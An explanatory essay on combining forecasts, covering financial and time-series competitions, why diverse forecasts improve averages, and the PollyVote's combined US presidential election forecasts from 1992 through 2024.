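The M6 competition was about financial markets, where good forecasts are much harder to make. Every month for a year, starting in 2022, entrants estimated the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would rank in each fifth of the group by return. Fewer than a quarter of the teams beat a forecast that gave every fifth a 20% chance. The organisers still found some value in pooling the teams' forecasts. Entrants submitted their forecasts before the returns existed, so they could not have tuned their methods to the results.

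Since M5, several companies have released pretrained time-series models, which learn from huge collections of series and can then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. *TimeCopilot*, published by Azul Garza and Renée Rosillo in 2025, combines several of these models by taking the median. It achieved the best probabilistic accuracy up to that time on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 23 datasets. Combining therefore still helps with models of this kind. But they learn from much of the same public data, so their errors are probably highly correlated, which limits the gain from adding more of them. Evidence on the median is mixed. In *A Comparative Analysis of Combination Operators in Heterogeneous Ensembles*, de Albuquerque and de Oliveira combined nine statistical and machine-learning models, and the simple mean beat the median.

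### Which forecasts to combine

A forecast can improve a combination by being accurate or by differing from the others. For a simple average, the two effects fit into one equation:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

Suppose 100 people visit the museum. Forecasts of 96 and 98 have an average squared error of 10, and each is 1 away from their average of 97. Subtracting the square of that distance gives the squared error of the average, 10 − 1 = 9, so the average misses by 3. Forecasts of 96 and 110 have an average squared error of 58, but each is 7 away from their average of 103. The squared error of the average is 58 − 49 = 9, so it again misses by 3. The forecast of 110 is five times as far off as the forecast of 98, but averaging either one with 96 gives an equally accurate result.

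Batchelor and Dua studied how diversity among 22 economists affected the accuracy of their combined forecasts. They classified the economists by theory, such as Keynesian or monetarist, and by forecasting method. Combining the two forecasts that differed most in theory reduced the error by 23%, compared with 11% for the two most alike. Differences in method helped less, and Armstrong suggests this is because many of the economists used more than one method.

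Gerald Lobo and R. D. Nair found a similar pattern in 1990 with quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Combining two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the typical percentage error by 0.6%, combining two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and combining analysts' forecasts with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%. People and statistical models make different errors, so combining their forecasts is useful even if neither is especially accurate.

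Armstrong recommends using at least five forecasts when they are cheap to get. Estimates of the best number vary, partly because the correlation between forecast errors varies. Robin Hogarth recommended between six and 20 experts on theoretical grounds, while Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield put the best number between five and nine. When Alison and Robert Ashton combined forecasts of the number of advertising pages in *Time* magazine, using four experts reduced the error by about 3.5%, and the gains after the fifth were small.

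When many forecasters are available, dropping the weak ones can improve the average. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking people by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their last few forecasts, and averaging the top five. They tested this in simulations and on 90 existing data sets. Averaging everyone does badly when a few people know much more than the rest, and following the best person does badly when ability is similar or hard to identify. The average of the top five did well in both situations. Five people are enough to cancel many individual mistakes, and a poor ranking does limited harm because the five still get equal weights.

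Choosing only the most accurate methods to combine can leave a pool of near-duplicates. According to Wang and colleagues, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler therefore proposed two screens in 2020. One removes any method that does worse than a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, and the other excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated. They also recommend checking how much a method's accuracy varies across series, because a method that is usually accurate but sometimes far off may be a worse choice than a steady one with the same average error.

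Competitions that reward only the winner can make forecasts more diverse, because an entrant gains little by being close to everyone else. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) found that the best strategy in such contests is to exaggerate one's private information and play down what everyone knows. This makes the individual forecasts less accurate but their simple average more accurate, because an average otherwise gives private information too little weight, as Granger had argued.

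### Combining in firms

Business forecasters took up combining early, at least informally. Douglas Dalrymple surveyed American companies about sales forecasting in 1987, and 134 replied. Of these, 20% usually combined forecasts, 19% did so frequently, 29% sometimes and 32% never. Armstrong suspects that most of those that reported combining blended opinions informally rather than averaging forecasts by a fixed rule.

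People who combine forecasts by judgment can bring in their own biases. In a 1994 survey of sales forecasting by Nada Sanders and Karl Manrodt, 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low and 14.6% too high. A manager with a sales target to beat has a reason to favour the lowest forecast. Michael Lawrence and colleagues asked 35 people to forecast 68 monthly series from tables and from graphs, and then to combine the two sets by judgment. Combining them by judgment took longer and was less accurate than taking a simple average.

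A judgmental forecast is still useful as part of an average. In 1986 Charles Weinberg compared managers' forecasts of attendance at 15 performing-arts events with those of an econometric model. The managers had seen the model's forecasts before making their own, but their average error was 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for the model. A simple average of the two forecasts had an error of 28.9%. The managers presumably had information about the events that wasn't in the model, but gave it too much weight.

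Combining forecasts also takes more computing time. Petropoulos and Svetunkov point out that a large retailer may need close to a million forecasts a day. Their four-method combination took between 1.9 and 4.5 seconds per series on a laptop, while exponential smoothing alone took less than one second. At three seconds each, a million forecasts would take that laptop about 35 days, so a retailer has to decide whether a few per cent improvement in accuracy is worth the extra computers. Computing time is no reason for a manager to avoid averaging three forecasts of next year's sales.

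In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll offered a psychological explanation for the reluctance to average forecasts. If one forecaster typically misses by 10 visitors and another by 14, many people expect the average of their forecasts to miss by 12, and conclude that they should follow the better forecaster. They overlook bracketing, where one forecast is too high and the other too low. Bracketing brings the average's typical miss below 12 and, if it happens often enough, below 10.

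The mistake was common in their experiments, whether people worked from summary figures, individual forecasts or a general description. It became less common when the two forecasters bracketed the outcome more often, or when the bracketing was made easier to see. Larrick and Soll suggest that people get few chances to learn the benefits of averaging. A firm that chooses one forecaster can see how far that forecaster missed, but it won't see how an average would have done unless somebody calculates it.

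Even people who know about averaging may not want to use it. In three experiments, Mannes and colleagues found that people are drawn to experts and dislike averages of a whole crowd, but are much more willing to use the average of a few top performers. A firm might therefore find it easier to introduce an average of its five best forecasters than an average of all of them.

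## Combining election forecasts: the PollyVote, 1992 to 2012

In 2004 Armstrong and the political scientists Alfred Cuzán and Randall Jones started the PollyVote to demonstrate the combining of forecasts to a large audience. The project publishes combined forecasts of American presidential elections. Its name stands for "many" and "politics", and its mascot is a parrot because the method does little more than repeat other people's forecasts.

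The PollyVote forecasts the two-party vote share, which is a candidate's share of all votes cast for the Democrat or the Republican. The candidate who wins this vote usually becomes president, but not always, because the Electoral College decides the election from the results in each state. *Combining forecasts for elections* (Rothschild, 2015) also combines polls, economic and political data, and markets, but it forecasts the probability of winning each state.

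Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Forecasts: An Application to Elections*, tested the PollyVote's method on the six elections from 1992 to 2012. They combined forecasts from polls, statistical models, expert judgment and a betting market. They expected large gains from combining because election forecasters use very different methods and data, and because nobody knows beforehand which method will do best.

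### Turning polls into projections

Pollsters ask people how they would vote if the election were held today. Early leads tend to fade, so a poll taken in the summer usually exaggerates the leader's final margin. Early polls also tend to understate support for the party that holds the White House. Graefe and colleagues corrected for both with a method close to that of Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*. It uses a regression on past elections:

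V = α + β × P.

P is the incumbent party's share of two-party support in the polls on a given day of the campaign, and V is its share of the vote on Election Day. Both are in points above or below 50. The slope β is the fraction of a lead that usually lasts until the election, and the intercept α corrects for the polls' tendency to understate the incumbent party.

In data from 1952 to 2000, Erikson and Wlezien found that β was below 0.4 about 200 days before the election and rose to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign. If a president polls at 60%, 10 points above 50, and α is zero, the projection is 54% when β is 0.4 and 58% when β is 0.8.

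Graefe and colleagues averaged the polls released over the previous seven days and estimated a separate equation for each of the last 100 days of the campaign. They estimated the equations for each election from earlier elections only, ten for 1992 and fifteen for 2012.

In Erikson and Wlezien's results, regression reduced the error of the polls more than averaging did. In the five elections from 1988 to 2004, the latest polls missed the final vote by an average of 4.46 points over roughly the last 200 days. Regression projections from the same polls missed by 2.13 points, and a seven-day average of those projections missed by 1.7.

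### Models and experts

The statistical models assume that a presidential election is largely a verdict on the party in power. Most use two to five variables, typically measures of the economy and the president's popularity, and most modelers publish a forecast by the end of July. Graefe and colleagues used six models for 1992 and 22 for 2012.

Political scientists had already seen that averaging such models helps. Larry Bartels and John Zaller built 48 models of the 2000 election from different sets of variables. The typical model missed by 3.0 points, and the average of all 48 by 2.5. Jacob Montgomery and colleagues weighted six established models by their past performance and by how much each differed from the others. Over nine elections, this combination's error was 34% lower than the typical model's. But Graefe later calculated that it was 18% higher than a simple average's, another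 case of the forecast combination puzzle.

The project got its expert forecasts by surveying its own panels before the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Between 10 and 16 people answered each survey, mostly academics who study elections. The organisers left out anyone with a forecasting model, since the models were already a separate component. The experts never met, so nobody could sway the others by status or force of personality. In 2004 the organisers let them revise their estimates after seeing feedback, but later dropped this step because the experts rarely changed their minds.

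The gain from averaging experts varies widely between elections. Graefe and colleagues recalculated it from newspaper and newsletter surveys that predate their panels. In 1992 the average of ten experts was 4% more accurate than the typical expert, while in 2000 the average of fifteen was 72% more accurate.

### The Iowa Electronic Markets

The betting market was the Iowa Electronic Markets, which economists at the University of Iowa started in 1988. According to the University of Iowa (2016), they got the idea when Jesse Jackson won that year's Democratic primary in Michigan, which no poll had predicted. They wondered whether a market would predict elections better than asking voters about their intentions.

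Traders buy and sell contracts with real money. A vote-share contract pays $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the two-party vote, so it pays 52 cents if the candidate gets 52%. A trader who expects 52% can profit on average by buying below 52 cents or selling above it, and such trades push the price towards what traders expect. In August 2012, soon after Mitt Romney chose Paul Ryan as his running mate, the University of Iowa reported that Barack Obama's contract had risen to 54 cents, a forecast of 54%, which was 2 points more than he won.

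The market is small, with a limit of $500 per trader and, according to Berg and Rietz in *Market Design, Manipulation, and Accuracy in Political Prediction Markets*, only 197 active traders in the 2012 vote-share market. Even so, its forecasts on the eve of presidential elections have missed by an average of 1.13 points. Berg and Rietz, who help to run the market, explain why it is hard to manipulate. Anyone can buy one contract on each candidate from the exchange for $1. If a manipulator offers 53 cents for one contract while somebody else offers 48 cents for the other, any trader can buy the pair for $1, sell both for $1.01 and keep a cent without risk. These sales push the manipulated price back down.

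Supporters of the market often compare it with polls. *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, compared its prices with 964 national polls from the 1988 to 2004 elections and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. Erikson and Wlezien objected that the market should be compared with projections from polls, because a price is a forecast of Election Day and a poll isn't. Over the same five elections, the market's average error was 2.41 points, slightly more than the 2.13 points for projections from the latest polls.

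Erikson and Wlezien also studied a second type of Iowa contract, which pays $1 if the candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise. Its prices overstated the chances of candidates who were far behind, and probabilities calculated from the polls were closer to the outcome than the prices were on 87% of days. The PollyVote uses only the vote-share contracts.

Later evidence is less favourable to the polls. *Prediction markets vs polls*, a study of the 2008 and 2012 elections, reports that the markets were more accurate and that adjusting the polls, if anything, increased the markets' advantage. A forecaster in 2004 would have had no firm grounds for choosing between polls and markets.

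Graefe and colleagues averaged the Iowa prices over seven days because traders sometimes copy one another and cause brief jumps. Averaging made the market's forecasts about 10% more accurate.

### Averaging within methods, then across them

The PollyVote first averages the forecasts within each of its four methods, then averages the four results, giving each a weight of 25%. There were no expert panels before 2004, so for 1992, 1996 and 2000 the calculation uses the other three methods, with a weight of one third each.

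The two steps keep the method with the most forecasts from dominating. In 2012 there were 22 models, about 14 experts in each survey, one poll projection and one market. A simple average of these 38 forecasts would have given the models 58% of the weight and the market less than 3%. With two steps, the market got 25% and each model just over 1%. The models use similar methods and data, so averaging them first keeps near-duplicates from getting too much weight, as in the earlier three-forecast example.

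Graefe and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no strong evidence about which method was best and too few elections to estimate weights from. Another reason, given in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), is that among six models covering the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, those that did well in one election tended to do badly in the next.

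The PollyVote's organisers think that when the weights are chosen matters even more than what the weights are. Forecasters who choose weights while making the forecast may pick the ones that produce the result they hope for, perhaps without noticing. The organisers therefore fix the procedure before they collect the forecasts.

Equal weighting still requires judgment about what counts as a separate method. For its published 2012 forecast, the project split off "index models", which use information such as the candidates' biographies and voters' opinions of how well each candidate would handle the issues. This gave five components weighted 20% each and raised the combined weight of all the statistical models from 25% to 40%.

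### Three models of the 2012 election

Graefe and colleagues use three models from 2012 to show when averaging helps. Obama won 52.0% of the two-party vote. Alan Abramowitz's model had forecast 50.6%, Carl Klarner's 51.2% and Erikson and Wlezien's 52.6%.

| Models | Forecasts | Errors, ignoring signs | Typical error | Average forecast | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowitz and Klarner | 50.6 and 51.2 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.1 | 50.9 | 1.1 |
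| Abramowitz and Erikson–Wlezien | 50.6 and 52.6 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 51.6 | 0.4 |

The first two forecasts were both too low, so averaging them did only as well, on average, as picking one at random. In the second pair, one forecast was too low and the other too high, and the error of their average was 60% smaller than the typical error of the two forecasts.

The average of the second pair was also more accurate than either model. When two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, with a smaller error a and a larger error b, their average misses by (b − a)/2. This is less than a when b is less than 3a. Here the errors were 0.6 and 1.4 points, and 1.4 is less than 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the Erikson–Wlezien forecast had been 52.4%, the average would have missed by 0.5 points, more than that model's 0.4.

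### Results for six elections

Graefe and colleagues calculated a forecast for each of the last 100 days before each election, 600 in all. They averaged the absolute errors within each election, calculated the percentage by which the PollyVote's error was smaller, and averaged these percentages across the elections. A negative number in the table means that the PollyVote did worse.

| PollyVote's error reduction (%) compared with | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | Average |
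|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical poll | 61 | 73 | 52 | 77 | 14 | 77 | 59 |
| Typical model | 47 | 48 | 64 | 87 | 20 | 84 | 58 |
| Typical expert | – | – | – | 77 | 14 | 73 | 55 |
| Market, daily price | 27 | −19 | −2 | 40 | −27 | 75 | 16 |
| Average of the experts | – | – | – | 70 | 4 | 72 | 49 |
| Average of the models | 44 | 9 | 64 | 86 | −39 | 37 | 34 |
| Poll projections | −26 | 30 | −3 | 51 | 49 | 63 | 27 |
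| Market, seven-day average | 27 | −32 | −19 | 24 | −30 | 74 | 7 |

The first three rows have the largest numbers, but they compare the PollyVote with a single poll, model or expert picked at random. Few people who follow elections closely rely on one poll. The 59% also includes the effect of the regression, which would have improved the polls even without combining methods. The last four rows are a better test of the second step, because each compares the PollyVote with the best forecast that Graefe and colleagues could get from one method.

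On that test, the PollyVote clearly improved on the experts and models, and on average it beat the poll projections. It was only 7% better than the smoothed market, and the market was more accurate in 1996, 2000 and 2008. Erikson and Wlezien's figures help to explain the 1996 and 2000 results, because the market missed by only about one point over roughly the last 200 days of those campaigns, which left little to improve.

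After the financial crisis hit in mid-September 2008, Obama's lead in the polls grew. The regression treated much of this lead as temporary, as such leads had been in most earlier campaigns, but it lasted. The poll projections were 40% less accurate than the typical raw poll that year, and including them made the PollyVote less accurate than the average of the models. Discounting poll leads improves forecasts on average, but it fails when a late change in the race lasts.

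The 2017 chapter reports an average error of 1.0 percentage points for the PollyVote over the six elections, compared with 1.3 for the market, 2.5 for the models and 2.8 for the polls. Graefe and colleagues also found that the PollyVote predicted the right winner of the popular vote on 97% of the 600 days, compared with 80% for the market's daily price.

### When combining helped most

Graefe and colleagues compared every possible combination of methods for the three elections with all four components. A combination's gain here is the reduction in error compared with its typical component.

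| Combination, 2004 to 2012 | Days with bracketing | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Models and poll projections | 33% | 17% |
| Models and market | 60% | 28% |
| Market and experts | 43% | 29% |
| Average of all pairs | 41% | 23% |
| Average of all groups of three | 61% | 37% |
| Models, market and experts | 68% | 48% |
| All four methods | 72% | 48% |

If each method were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, two methods would bracket the result half the time, three would do so 75% of the time and four 87.5%. The observed figures are lower, so the methods tended to miss in the same direction, which is unsurprising since traders and experts all read the polls. Graefe and colleagues suggest that models and poll projections make the weakest pair because many models already include some measure of public opinion. Models combine better with experts or the market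 because people can consider events in a particular campaign that the models leave out.

The gain from averaging two methods depends on more than how often they bracket the outcome. The models and the market bracketed it much more often than the market and the experts did, but averaging helped about as much in both cases. If one forecast is 4 points too high and the other 1 point too low, they bracket the outcome, but their average still misses it by 1.5 points.

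The gain also depends on how far the component forecasts disagree. Graefe and colleagues grouped the 600 days by the gap between the highest and lowest component forecast, in one-point steps. The figures below average their results over wider steps.

| Gap between highest and lowest forecast | Days | Error reduction compared with the typical component |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 126 | 4% |
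| 2 to 4 points | 285 | 43% |
| 4 to 6 points | 139 | 47% |
| More than 6 points | 50 | 48% |

Averaging brought almost no gain when the forecasts were within 2 points of one another. When they were further apart, the gain was large, but it rose only slightly as the gap widened. Forecasters can measure the gap before the election, so they can use it to judge when averaging is likely to matter.

Combining also helped more early in the campaign. About 100 days before the election, the PollyVote's error was nearly 1.5 points smaller than the typical component's. The difference shrank as the component forecasts converged, then grew again between a month and two weeks before the election, around the time of the televised debates. Graefe and colleagues left the reason for this increase to later research.

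### How much six elections can prove

The 600 daily forecasts provide far less evidence than 600 separate tests would. A method that is 2 points too high one day will probably be about 2 points too high the next, and all the forecasts in a campaign are compared with the same result. Erikson and Wlezien caution that the daily observations in their own data aren't independent events and that their inferences rest on five elections.

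Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, study the similar problem of judging a forecaster by the results in many states. The variance of a method's average score is the formula from the first section, s² × (r + (1 − r)/N), divided by the number of elections, where N is the number of forecasts in each election and r is the correlation between their scores. Only more elections can reduce the part that comes from shared errors. With one forecast a day for 100 days in each of six elections, and an assumed correlation of 0.9 between days, the 600 forecasts contain about as much information as seven independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much as twelve.

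Grimmer and colleagues mainly studied forecasts of the probability of winning. They calculated that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than somebody tossing a coin. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), agreed that the small number of elections limits what anyone can learn about accuracy from the data alone. Forecasts of vote shares are easier to judge, because the size of an error is more informative than whether the forecast picked the winner, but there are just as few elections to judge them by.

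Graefe and colleagues ran no significance tests. They cite Armstrong, who argued in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (2007) that researchers should use effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications instead. The election study gives effect sizes but no confidence intervals. Treating the six yearly percentages as independent observations gives a rough 95% interval of about 34% to 84% for the gain over the typical poll, so the PollyVote's advantage is very unlikely to be luck. The interval for the gain over the smoothed market runs from −37% to 51%, so it is unclear which is better.

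The comparison with the market also depends heavily on one election, 2012, when the PollyVote's error was 74% smaller than the smoothed market's. Without that year, the PollyVote's average gain of 7% over the market becomes a loss of 6%. The evidence from the comparison with experts is weaker still, because it comes from three elections, and in one of them the PollyVote was only 4% better than the experts' average.

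Hindsight is another possible problem, because the project calculated its forecasts for 1992, 1996 and 2000 after those elections. Its founders chose the four methods in 2004, when they already knew how each had done in the earlier elections. The project published its forecasts for 2004, 2008 and 2012 in advance, but the study recalculates them with one uniform procedure, which differs in places from what was published at the time. Hindsight does not seem to have improved the PollyVote's results much. Compared with the smoothed market, the PollyVote was 8% worse on average in the three earlier elections and 23% better in the three later ones.

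Graefe and colleagues run the PollyVote and also evaluated it. To address this, they disclose their data and invite others to build on the work. They fixed the procedure in advance and gave every component the same weight, which left them much less opportunity to tune the method than if they had estimated weights. They accept that better knowledge of each method's record might improve on equal weights.

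The strongest defence of the PollyVote is the record of its published forecasts. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Combined Forecasts for the 2012 Presidential Election*, report that its final forecasts missed by 0.3 points in 2004, 0.7 in 2008 and 0.9 in 2012. The average miss was 0.6 points, compared with 1.7 for Gallup's final polls. The PollyVote also named the right winner of the popular vote every day for eight months before the 2004 election, 14 months before the 2008 election and 22 months before the 2012 election. Because these daily forecasts cover only three elections, they amount to three correct calls, which coin tosses would match one time in eight. Graefe and colleagues concluded that the problem of accuracy in presidential forecasts "has largely been solved", but three elections are far too few to support that claim.

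The PollyVote's published forecast for 2012 was more accurate than any of its components. From January 1 to the eve of the election, it missed by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.96 for the market, 1.03 for the experts, 1.16 for the polls, 1.99 for the econometric models and 2.40 for the index models. Although the index models were the least accurate component, the PollyVote would have done worse if it had not weighted them separately.

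Graefe and colleagues also compared the PollyVote with FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting blog, which was then part of the *New York Times*. From June 1 onwards, the PollyVote's average error was 0.36 points and FiveThirtyEight's was 0.59. FiveThirtyEight was more accurate shortly before the election, when fresh polls were plentiful and the PollyVote's slower components, such as models published in the summer, added little.

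## Combined election forecasts since 2012

The PollyVote has done worse since 2012. Hillary Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote in 2016 and Kamala Harris won 49.2% in 2024, and in both years most of the components overestimated the Democrat's share. Averaging can't cancel errors in the same direction, so the combined forecast was only slightly better than its typical component in 2016 and no better in 2024.

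### The 2016 election

For 2016 the PollyVote project added citizen forecasts as a sixth component, alongside polls, the Iowa market, experts, econometric models and index models. Citizen forecasts come from surveys that ask people who they think will win, not how they will vote. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (Graefe, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports that the majority named the right winner in 89% of 217 such surveys between 1932 and 2012.

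A regression on past elections turns the answers into a vote share. The version in PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* is

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E,

where V is the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote and E is the fraction of respondents who expect it to win, leaving out those who name neither major party. If 60% expect it to win, the forecast is 50.9%. The forecast can never fall below 41.4% or rise above 57.3%, which probably helps its accuracy when elections are close.

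The table ranks the components by their average error over the last 100 days of the 2016 campaign, using figures from Graefe and colleagues. The earlier averages start in 1992, except for experts (2004) and index models (2008).

| Forecast | Average error up to 2012 | Average error in 2016 | Clinton's share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen forecasts | 1.2 | 1.1 | too high |
| Econometric models | 2.5 | 1.5 | too low |
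| Polls | 2.8 | 1.6 | too high |
| PollyVote | 1.0 | 1.9 | too high |
| Experts | 1.5 | 2.1 | too high |
| Index models | 1.4 | 2.6 | too high |
| Iowa market | 1.3 | 4.8 | too high |

In the last 100 days before the 2016 US presidential election, the PollyVote's typical component missed by 2.3 points and the PollyVote itself by 1.9. The PollyVote did better only because the econometric models underestimated Clinton's vote share, which offset some of the other components' overestimates. Averaging within a component didn't help much when its forecasts erred in the same direction. For example, 75 of the 77 individual expert forecasts from that period overestimated Clinton's share.

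The Iowa market had been the PollyVote's second most accurate component before 2016. That year it missed by 4.8 points, which added 0.8 points to the PollyVote's error because the market had a weight of one sixth. Anyone who had relied on the market alone because of its record would have done far worse than the PollyVote. Graefe and colleagues can only speculate about the cause of the miss, but they note that the market's traders tend to be well educated and fairly well off, and may have disliked Donald Trump.

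The PollyVote's final forecast was 52.5% for Clinton, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, and it missed by 1.4 points. It was right that she would win the popular vote, but it also gave her 323 electoral votes, and she lost the Electoral College by 304 to 227.

### Errors that all pollsters share

Averaging polls does not remove errors that the pollsters share, and these errors determine the minimum variance in the formula from the first section. Since 2016, that minimum has been high in presidential election years.

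The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) measures errors on the margin between the two candidates. If polls put a race at 52 to 48 and it ends 50 to 50, the margin is off by 4 points but the vote share by 2, so AAPOR's figures must be halved for comparison with the PollyVote's. The table gives the averages from AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) for polls of all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign.

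| Election | Average error on the margin, ignoring direction | Average overstatement of the Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The two columns would be equal if every poll had missed in the Democrats' favour, and they are nearly equal in 2020 and 2024. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) found that the 2020 error for the national popular vote was the largest in 40 years.

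In 2020, state polls missed in the same direction. FiveThirtyEight forecast that Joe Biden would win Wisconsin by 8.3 points and Pennsylvania by 4.7, but he won them by 0.6 and 1.2 (Fortune, 2020). *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020), by the makers of *The Economist*'s model, found that some of the polling errors were in the same places as in 2016.

AAPOR traces much of the 2024 error to people whom most pollsters had trouble measuring. Polls reached too few Republicans in Republican-leaning areas, overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters, and underestimated how many people who hadn't voted in 2020 would turn out. Most pollsters also assumed that turnout would be spread across the country as in 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. Taking a larger sample or waiting until the last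 day to poll doesn't fix these problems. Trump won by 1.5 points, but AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025) reports that its survey had Harris ahead by 2.0 points at 5 p.m. on Election Day.

The 2024 polls also agreed closely with one another. Some observers suspected "herding", where pollsters adjust their results to match their competitors', but AAPOR found no evidence of it and thinks the more likely reason is that more firms now weight their samples by political variables such as past votes. Either way, close agreement between polls is weak evidence that their shared error is small.

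Moving every poll average towards the Republicans is not a reliable correction for the shared error, because the error changes in size and direction between elections. This correction would have worked in 2020 and 2024, but polls overstated the Democrats by only 0.1 points in the 2018 midterms, and in 2022 they overstated the Republicans by 0.6. A forecaster who had corrected the 2022 polls for the 2020 bias of 4.6 points would have been 5.2 points off. According to AAPOR, polls have underestimated each party about equally often since the 1930s.

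The other remedy is to add forecasts that don't depend on polls. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) tested this on the four elections from 2004 to 2016 with 452 expert forecasts, a polling average and five models that ignore polls about the candidates. Experts and polls missed in the same direction in all four elections, so adding an expert to the polls reduced the polls' error by only 5%. The models were much less accurate, with an average error of 3.2 points against 1.5 for the polls. But they missed in the opposite direction in 2004 and 2016, and an equally weighted average of all three had an error of 1.2 points, 19% below that of the polls.

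### The new structure

Before the 2020 election, the project reorganised its components into four groups with a weight of 25% each:

- Polls, as averaged by several poll aggregators.
- Expectations, which combine citizens, experts and "crowds" (betting markets and forecasting websites).
- Models, divided into those that look at the incumbent party's record, those that look at what voters expect of the candidates, and mixtures, which often include polls.
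- Naive forecasts, which assume that little changes or that nobody can tell which way things will go. One simply gives each candidate 50%.

The expectations of citizens, experts and traders made up half of the PollyVote in 2016. The PollyVote website says that merging them avoids giving them too much weight, which makes sense because all three groups follow the polls. The Iowa market's weight in the 2024 version was 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 4%. At that weight, its 2016 error would have added 0.2 points to the combined error instead of 0.8.

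The PollyVote includes naive forecasts to reflect uncertainty, and Graefe expects them to improve the average because their errors tend not to correlate with those of the other groups. They move the PollyVote about a quarter of the way towards an even split. This helps when the other groups overstate the leader's vote share and hurts when they understate it, as could easily happen in a landslide.

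Graefe (2023), in *Embrace the differences*, compared the old and new structures on the five elections from 2004 to 2020. The new structure's error averaged 0.8 points over the last 100 days before each election, 8% less than the old one's and less than that of any single component. He concludes that diversity should matter more than past accuracy when choosing which forecasts to combine. This fits the theory, but the improvement was less than a tenth of a point. Four of the five elections were over when the project chose the new structure, so only 2020 tested it out of sample.

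### The 2024 election

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) gives the project's forecast as of October 8, four weeks before the vote. The errors below are relative to Harris's final share of 49.19%, reported in ECU's *DR. LOCKERBIE’S 2024 PRESIDENTIAL ELECTION FORECAST*.

| Forecast | Harris's share (%) | Error (points too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecasts | 49.9 | 0.7 |
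| Models | 50.4 | 1.2 |
| PollyVote | 50.8 | 1.6 |
| Expectations | 51.2 | 2.0 |
| Polls | 51.5 | 2.3 |
| *Within expectations:* citizens | 49.5 | 0.3 |
| *Within expectations:* experts | 52.0 | 2.8 |
| *Within expectations:* crowds | 52.2 | 3.0 |

All four groups of forecasts were too high, so the PollyVote's error equaled their average error. The naive forecasts reduced that error, since the average of the other three groups would have been 51.0%, an error of 1.8 points. Citizen forecasts were the most accurate of the established methods, as in 2016, but the new structure gave them a weight of only one twelfth.

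Only three forecasts underestimated Harris's vote share, and all came from academic models that don't use polls about the candidates. Carlos Algara and colleagues forecast 47.2%, Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck 48.1%, and Brad Lockerbie 49.1%, which was almost exactly right. The three models' combined weight in the PollyVote was too small to change its forecast much.

Before the election, Graefe pointed out that forecasts based on polls were more favourable to Harris than the others, and that the polls might be overestimating her lead. He still thought a Trump win in the popular vote was unlikely, and he kept to the fixed procedure.

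Following forecasts that don't use polls wouldn't have been a safe rule in any case, because the accuracy depends on which ones a forecaster follows. Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024) reports that the economy, special elections and Washington state's primary together suggested a Democratic lead of 2 to 4 points. Split Ticket's polling average had Harris ahead by just over one point, which was closer to the result.

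### Vote shares and electoral votes

A perfect forecast of the 2016 popular vote would have pointed to the wrong president. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, and Trump won several Midwestern states and Pennsylvania by about 100,000 votes in all. Forecasting the Electoral College therefore means forecasting the close states, and such forecasts can be combined in two ways.

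The simpler way is to average the forecasters' electoral vote totals. Suppose three models put Harris's share in Pennsylvania, which has 19 electoral votes, at 49%, 49.5% and 50.6%. Only one model has her winning the state, so averaging the totals gives her a third of its electoral votes, or 6.3. The other way is to average the vote shares first, which gives 49.7%, so she loses the state and gets none of its electoral votes.

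In 2024, averaging the models' state vote shares gave a different result from averaging their electoral vote totals. Five models in a special issue of a political science journal forecast every state, and their electoral vote totals for Harris were 197, 226, 237, 256 and 289, an average of 241. Mongrain and Stegmaier (2024), in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, published three weeks before the election, averaged the five models' vote shares in each state and got 226 for Harris and 312 for Trump, which was the exact result. One of the five models, by Peter Enns and colleagues, also gave 226. An exact match takes luck, and this is a single election, but the method is sound because it averages the vote shares, where errors can cancel.

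Averaging forecasts of electoral votes can prevent large errors. The Center for Politics reports that two academic forecasts for 2020 overestimated Trump's electoral votes by 114 and 130, and a third underestimated them by 164. The average of the three would have been 27 too high and would have correctly predicted Biden's win, unlike the first two forecasts.

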